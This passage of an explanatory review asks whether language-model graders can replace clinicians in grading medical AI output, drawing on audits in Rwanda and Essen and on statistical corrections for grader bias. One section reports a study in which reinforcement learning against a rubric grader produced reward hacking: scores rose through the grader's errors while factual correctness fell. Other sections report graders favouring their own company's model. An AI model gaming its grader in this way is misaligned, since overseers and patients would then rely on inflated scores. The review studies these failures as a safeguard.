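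Weighted kappa averaged 0.32 between two clinicians, 0.22 between a clinician and a model, and 0.53 between two models. Clinicians agreed with each other more than with the models, but this may be partly or entirely because the clinicians had discussed their scores and the models had not.

In the study's main test, a grader counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a higher score are multiplied when an answer is one standard deviation longer.

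| Grader | Equivalent criteria (of 11) | Overall strictness | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.1-Opus | 4 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much too strict | 1.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | Much too lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | 1.20 |

Equivalence in this sense is weak evidence that a grader can replace clinicians. A grader that gave every answer the clinicians' average score on each criterion would pass on all 11 without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Claude's equivalence on four criteria is therefore not enough to justify replacing clinicians on those four. Its failure on the other seven does not rule out replacing them there, because a team can correct a grader that is only too strict or too lenient.

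Combining the models helped little. The best weighted panel was equivalent on five criteria, but Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A plain average of the five models was equivalent on only one criterion.

All the models gave virtually every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, meaning unfair differences based on traits such as age, sex or ethnicity, while the clinicians found fault with some. No correction can repair the models' scores, because scores that barely vary can't show which answers are worse. The study doesn't establish that the clinicians were right, however, since nobody had deliberately added biased answers.

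The effect of length is also harder to remove than strictness, because it favours whichever system writes more. If an answer has a 50% chance of reaching a certain score, one standard deviation of extra length raises that chance to 55% with clinicians, 72% with Claude and 77% with Gemini. Claude was the closest to clinicians overall but still had this bias, even though it was instructed to ignore length. Every grader except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content, the criterion that should penalize padding.

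Three of the graders did somewhat worse in Kinyarwanda, the local language. Their distance from the clinicians' average grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. Gemini's change was uncertain, and GPT-OSS came 0.13 points closer to the clinicians. Only 108 of the 524 items were in Kinyarwanda, so these figures are rough. The panels' results hardly changed with the language.

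Williams and colleagues tested the models with one simple prompt and no further training. They acknowledge that giving the models Rwandan treatment guidelines or information about local diseases might have narrowed the gap. All five models are also now old. The audit is good evidence that a hospital can't give a general-purpose model a rubric and expect it to grade as a clinician would, but it doesn't show how well a carefully prepared model could do.

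### Six graders and German hospital texts

Pakull and colleagues audited six open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. Many European hospitals have little choice but to do so, because privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The texts came from University Hospital Essen and covered all three grading formats. For each format, the team took a grader that had done well and worked out which decisions would change if it replaced the clinicians.

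| Format | Texts | Result of replacing the clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of reports, 97 of nursing records | 57.2% of rating categories changed | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9–58.4% |
| Pass or fail | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5–18% |

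The team chose these graders on the same texts, so the figures probably flatter them.

The 57.2% is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because a single clinician would also often differ from the panel. The average errors include that comparison. On the nursing summaries, clinicians were on average 0.82 points from the panel's median, and most automatic graders were about as close. On the report summaries from the same hospital, clinicians were on average 0.53 points away, and every automatic grader did significantly worse. The claim that automatic graders match clinicians therefore held for the nursing summaries but not for the report summaries.

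Overall agreement looked good on both sets, with an AC2 of up to 0.86 on nursing summaries and 0.87 on report summaries. AC2 can be this high even if most grades change category, because it counts neighbouring grades on a five-point scale as 94% agreement.

On report summaries, the selected grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.31 points too high for succinctness, 0.66 too high for accuracy and 0.48 too low for thoroughness. The inflated accuracy scores are the most worrying, because they make summaries with errors look safer than they are. A team could subtract a constant error, but it would need a separate correction for each kind of document, because the grader's usefulness scores were 0.54 points too high on report summaries and 0.21 too low on nursing summaries.

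Automatic graders did worst when choosing between two summaries, one written by a clinician and one by a model. Clinicians chose the human-written summary in 84.6% of decisions and the model's in 7.4%, while gpt-oss-120b chose the model's in 33.7%. One of the five questions was which summary seemed more human-written, so part of the clinicians' preference for the human summaries was the correct answer to that question. Individual clinicians matched the panel's majority 91% of the time, and no automatic grader did as well overall, although each clinician's own vote helped form that majority.

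Pakull and colleagues also showed the graders each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The graders changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases, and all switched more often to the model's summary than to the human one. Qwen3-235B, one of the graders, had written the model summaries, but others favoured them even more, so a preference for its own writing can't be the main cause. Pakull and colleagues suspect that the graders share a preference for the surface style of model-written text. If so, using a panel of models from different companies would not cancel it out.

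In the pass-or-fail test, the best grader found 90% of the serious errors and the worst, MedGemma, found 13%. The best grader also raised many false alarms. Its published agreement with the oncologists implies that it flagged roughly two in five sections, but the width of the confidence interval suggests that only 80 or 90 of the 710 sections contained a serious error.

The grader's 10% miss rate is hard to compare with a human's because the reference labels counted an error if either of two oncologists had marked it. Each oncologist alone would therefore also have missed some. If the published agreement between the two refers to the same labels, each found only a little over half of the errors. The grader may therefore have missed fewer errors than one oncologist would, but with far more false alarms.

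Pakull and colleagues overstate their conclusion that the automatic graders' scores diverged most from the experts' when the experts were unanimous. As they acknowledge, the measure they used is strictest on unanimous items. The average error in the scores was slightly smaller on those items than on disputed ones.

All six models scored worse as graders when given the guidelines used to train the clinicians. Sample gradings improved three models' scores, but no type of prompt improved any model in all three formats. The audit covers one hospital, only 35 pairs of discharge summaries and none of the leading closed models, some of which might do better.

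### The choice of grader

Two AI graders can score the same answers very differently, even with the same rubric. Dinc and Ardic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score four models' answers to 40 cases on blood vessel procedures. Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 431 of 480 points, which put it third, close behind the top two. GPT-4o gave the same answers 273 points, the lowest score of the four models.

The difference arose because Gemini had mixed up the cases 15 times and answered about the wrong patient. Claude gave these answers credit for sound reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost no credit. Dinc and Ardic consider both readings of the rubric legitimate, but even a well-reasoned plan is bad if it is for the wrong patient. A sentence in the rubric could have specified how to score such answers, so the study is as much a warning about vague rubrics as about graders.

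The ICC between the two graders was only 0.153. This figure is less reliable than the totals, because Dinc and Ardic had not kept GPT-4o's case-by-case scores for two of the four models and reconstructed them from the totals. Each grader also scored every answer only once, so some of the disagreement may be random. The study included no clinicians, so it can't show which grader was closer to their judgment. Each grader ranked the other's answers first rather than favouring its own.

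*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), which used newer models, did find that graders favoured their own company's model. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations, so a safe reply would acknowledge that information was missing. Four models from different companies replied to each conversation, and each model graded all 200 replies. After adjustment for general leniency, graders were more likely to approve replies from their own company's model. The effect was stronger than for nearly all the other 23 ways of matching the four graders to the four models (p = 0.04), and it was large enough to change which model looked safest.

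The four graders also approved 66% to 84% of a blinded sample of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The evidence that the graders are too lenient is weak, because the second clinician's rate is within their range. Afrasyab's own audit found that 14 of the 33 shortened messages in the sample could be answered as they stood.

Li and colleagues point out a more serious problem with using related models to write and grade text. If GPT models systematically fail to recognise a certain medical error, a GPT grader will approve GPT-written text that contains it. Using a grader from another family reduces this risk, but models trained on much the same medical literature may still share some errors.

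### Why matching clinicians is not enough

If an automatic grader did agree with clinicians as well as they agree with each other, its grades would be reliable but not necessarily correct, because clinicians can share a bias. For example, a grader that overlooked wrongly expanded abbreviations would agree very well with the doctors in Yesil's trial, who usually overlooked them too. The Rwandan graders agreed with each other much better than with the clinicians, which shows how easily shared habits can produce agreement.

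A single agreement figure can also hide rare, dangerous errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 discharge summaries contain a potentially fatal overdose. Two clinicians catch all 20 but disagree on 100 other summaries, mostly over whether a minor omission matters, so they agree on 90%. An automatic grader misses all 20 overdoses but disagrees with one of the clinicians on only 60 of the minor cases. It therefore agrees with that clinician on 92% and would meet the standard in the argument.

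Automatic graders can miss omissions even when they catch other errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 500 visit notes and had eight versions of a model grader compare each altered note with the intact one. The graders scored the altered note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. When shown one note at a time, none of the eight flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than intact ones. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems.

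Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions seems to be specific to models. This difficulty also casts doubt on Williams and colleagues' conclusion, from Rwanda, that model graders identify missing information better than irrelevant information. They based it on the models' average scores, which were closer to the clinicians' for omissions, but averages can match even if a grader marks down the wrong answers. Planted omissions are a better test, although they were planted in visit notes and the Rwandan texts were answers to questions.

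The grader detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked the note for each one, but it still missed most of them. One version of this method found 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. Another found 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

Training on physicians' grades does not necessarily remove such gaps. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, adjusted an automatic grader's instructions separately for each criterion until its scores came as close as possible to those of six physicians. On new cases, its average error for factual grounding fell from 1.22 to 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The error for safety went from 1.00 to 1.07, and the error for the quality of the final conclusion stayed at 1.67, which is worse than giving every report 1.5, since that score could never be off by more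 than 1.5 points. The average error across all the criteria was 0.78, which looks acceptable but does not show the larger errors on safety and the final conclusion.

Automatic graders may need more information as well as better instructions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of error in the work of AI agents that look up and enter data in health records. The graders caught some types more often than others. They needed the record system's responses to find errors that did not show in the agent's final answer. Models with special medical training did not necessarily do better, which fits MedGemma's poor results in Essen.

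### When developers optimise text for the grader

A validation study measures a grader's performance on texts that nobody wrote to score well with that grader. Once hospitals use the grader's scores to choose which system to buy, developers have a reason to change their systems until the scores rise. They can also automate this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

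In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this with medical questions and a small open-weight model. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Periodically, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, all three models rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% at the end. The score kept rising, but a growing share of the apparent progress was due to the grader's mistakes.

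With a stronger grader, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, but rubric-based and overall judgments still disagreed. The three judging models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

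The rubrics are a likely explanation, since about 90% of their points were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% were for avoiding something. A model can collect points for inclusion by writing more, and longer answers contain more false statements. This study used a panel of models as its standard, so clinicians might have judged the answers differently. But the three models rated the trained answers less favorably when they graded without the rubric, so the danger exists even with a strong grader.

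High agreement between an automatic grader and clinicians, measured before a system was optimised, is therefore poor evidence about the system's current texts. A hospital can protect itself by withholding its rubric and test cases from the developer and having clinicians grade a new sample after each major change to the system.

### When the model may be right

Supporters of automatic grading can reply that all these tests count clinicians' grades as correct. Williams and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a model disagrees with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer.

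An automatic grader could plausibly take a clinician's place, since models already outperform physicians on some clinical tasks. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 311 emergency cases reconstructed from real hospital records. The agent reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. But diagnosing a patient is a different task from finding a wrong dose in a summary. The study could also check diagnoses against those recorded at discharge, while a grading study usually has no independent answer to check grades against.

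Automatic graders sometimes find what clinicians overlook. In *OmitEHR*, a third reviewer often sided with the model against two internists who had agreed. If many of a grader's apparent mistakes are really the clinicians' mistakes, the published agreement figures understate how good the grader is.

Blinded re-review could settle much of this. A team gives new clinicians the texts on which the grader and the original clinicians disagreed. The new clinicians see both verdicts, with the reasons written in the same style, but don't know which came from the model. If they prefer the grader's verdict in 60 of 100 cases, the grader was right more often than the original clinicians on those texts. The team should also sort the results by severity, because the grader could be right in 60 disagreements about style but wrong in the other 40, about drug doses.

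The new clinicians also have to review some texts on which the grader and the earlier clinicians agreed. Otherwise nobody would discover the errors that both had missed. Planted errors would also help reveal such misses.

Fox and colleagues tried a small version of such a review. A physician looked at ten notes on which their fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary grader had given opposite results, and sided with the fact-by-fact method on all ten. That would happen by chance only about once in 500 such tests. But the physician was a co-author of the study. The review also compared only two automatic methods, so it shows that re-review can separate a better grader from a worse one, but not that either is better than a clinician.

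### Partial replacement

An automatic grader that can't replace clinicians may still take over part of their work. It is suited to ranking versions of the same system, because being equally strict or lenient with every version doesn't change their order. Pakull and colleagues consider this use reasonable if developers report the grader's known biases along with the scores.

But the grader's bias has to stay the same from version to version. If a new version writes longer summaries, a grader like Gemini-2.5-Pro may score it higher just for that. Changing the grader causes a similar problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the grader changes. A team that updates its grader should therefore regrade the old version's texts with the new one. Rankings of different companies' models need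 more caution than rankings of versions, because the models differ in style and one may be related to the grader.

Automatic grading is also suited to choosing which texts clinicians should read. Suppose 100 of 1,000 visit notes lack an important fact, and the fact-by-fact method performs as it did in the test by Fox and colleagues. It would flag about 25 of these 100 notes and 24 of the other 900. A clinician who read the 49 flagged notes would find about 25 with omissions, compared with about five in 49 notes chosen at random. The method would miss the other 75 or so notes with omissions.

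By contrast, the best pass-or-fail grader in Essen would have had clinicians reread about two fifths of the sections, including nine tenths of those with serious errors. A hospital can often adjust the balance between rereading and missed errors by changing the score at which it flags a text. It has to set this cutoff using its own documents, since none of the cutoffs that Fox and colleagues had set on their test notes worked on notes from commercial AI scribes. Clinicians also need to read a random sample of unflagged texts to find out how much the grader misses.

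### Correcting automatic scores with a human-graded sample

Hospitals also want to know what share of all their texts is acceptable, and for this purpose a biased grader can be very useful. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that the grader is biased, measuring the bias on texts that people have also graded, and subtracting it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for pass-or-fail grades:

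corrected pass rate = *P* − (*p* − *h*)

Here *P* is the grader's pass rate on all texts, *p* is its pass rate on the sample, and *h* is the clinicians' pass rate on the same sample.

Suppose an automatic grader passes 95% of 10,000 summaries. In a random sample of 300, it passes 285 (95%) and clinicians pass 273 (91%). The grader's pass rate in the sample is 4 points higher than the clinicians', so the estimate for all 10,000 is corrected from 95% to 91%.

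This is the same as the clinicians' figure, but the automatic grades change the estimate when the sample happens to be unusual. If the grader had passed 97% of the 300, the sample would probably have contained better summaries than the collection as a whole, and the corrected estimate would be 95% − (97% − 91%), or 89%.

The automatic grades can also narrow the uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is approximately

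*P*(1 − *P*)/*N* + (*d* − (*p* − *h*)²)/*n*

where *N* is the 10,000 automatic grades, *n* is the 300 human-graded texts, and *d* is the share of those 300 on which the grader and the clinicians differ. They must differ on at least 12 texts, since the grader passed 12 more. If they differ on exactly 12, *d* is 0.04. The first term is then about 0.000005 and the second 0.000128, so more than 95% of the variance comes from the 300.

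The pass rates would be the same if the grader and the clinicians disagreed on 28 texts, with the grader passing 20 that the clinicians failed and failing 8 that they passed. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals.

| Texts on which they differ | Corrected estimate | Clinicians' 300 grades alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88.7–93.3% | 87.8–94.2% |
| 28 | 87.5–94.5% | 87.8–94.2% |

With the better grader, the estimate is as precise as one from about 620 clinician grades alone, which saves more than 50 hours of grading at ten minutes per text. With the worse grader, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the clinicians' grades alone. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version that gives the automatic grades less weight when they track the clinicians' grades poorly. Even with the worse grader, this version would be slightly more precise than using the clinicians' grades alone.

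More automatic grades would barely reduce the margin of error. With 100,000 summaries and an automatic grader that differs from the clinicians on 12 of the 300 they graded, the margin would shrink only from 2.3 to 2.2 percentage points. If clinicians graded 1,200 texts instead of 300, it would fall to about 1.2.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the score in another way, using how often the grader passes texts that clinicians pass and fails texts that clinicians fail. In the example with 12 differences, the grader passes all 273 acceptable summaries and fails 15 of the 27 unacceptable ones, and this method also gives 91%. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it is less precise than subtracting the bias.

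The human-graded sample must be random and large enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that requires at least 15 human-graded items, because with very few, correcting the automatic grades can give a worse estimate than using the human grades alone. Fifteen is far too few for clinical text. If 9% of summaries are unacceptable, a sample of 15 will contain only one or two of them on average, and even 300 summaries may contain too few serious errors to measure how many the automatic grader misses.

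The correction moves the grader's average to the clinicians' average, so 91% is too high if the clinicians overlooked some errors. It also doesn't change the individual grades. A pass rate of 91% means that about 900 of the 10,000 summaries are unacceptable, but the grader failed only 500. So at least 400 unacceptable summaries passed, and the hospital does not know which ones.
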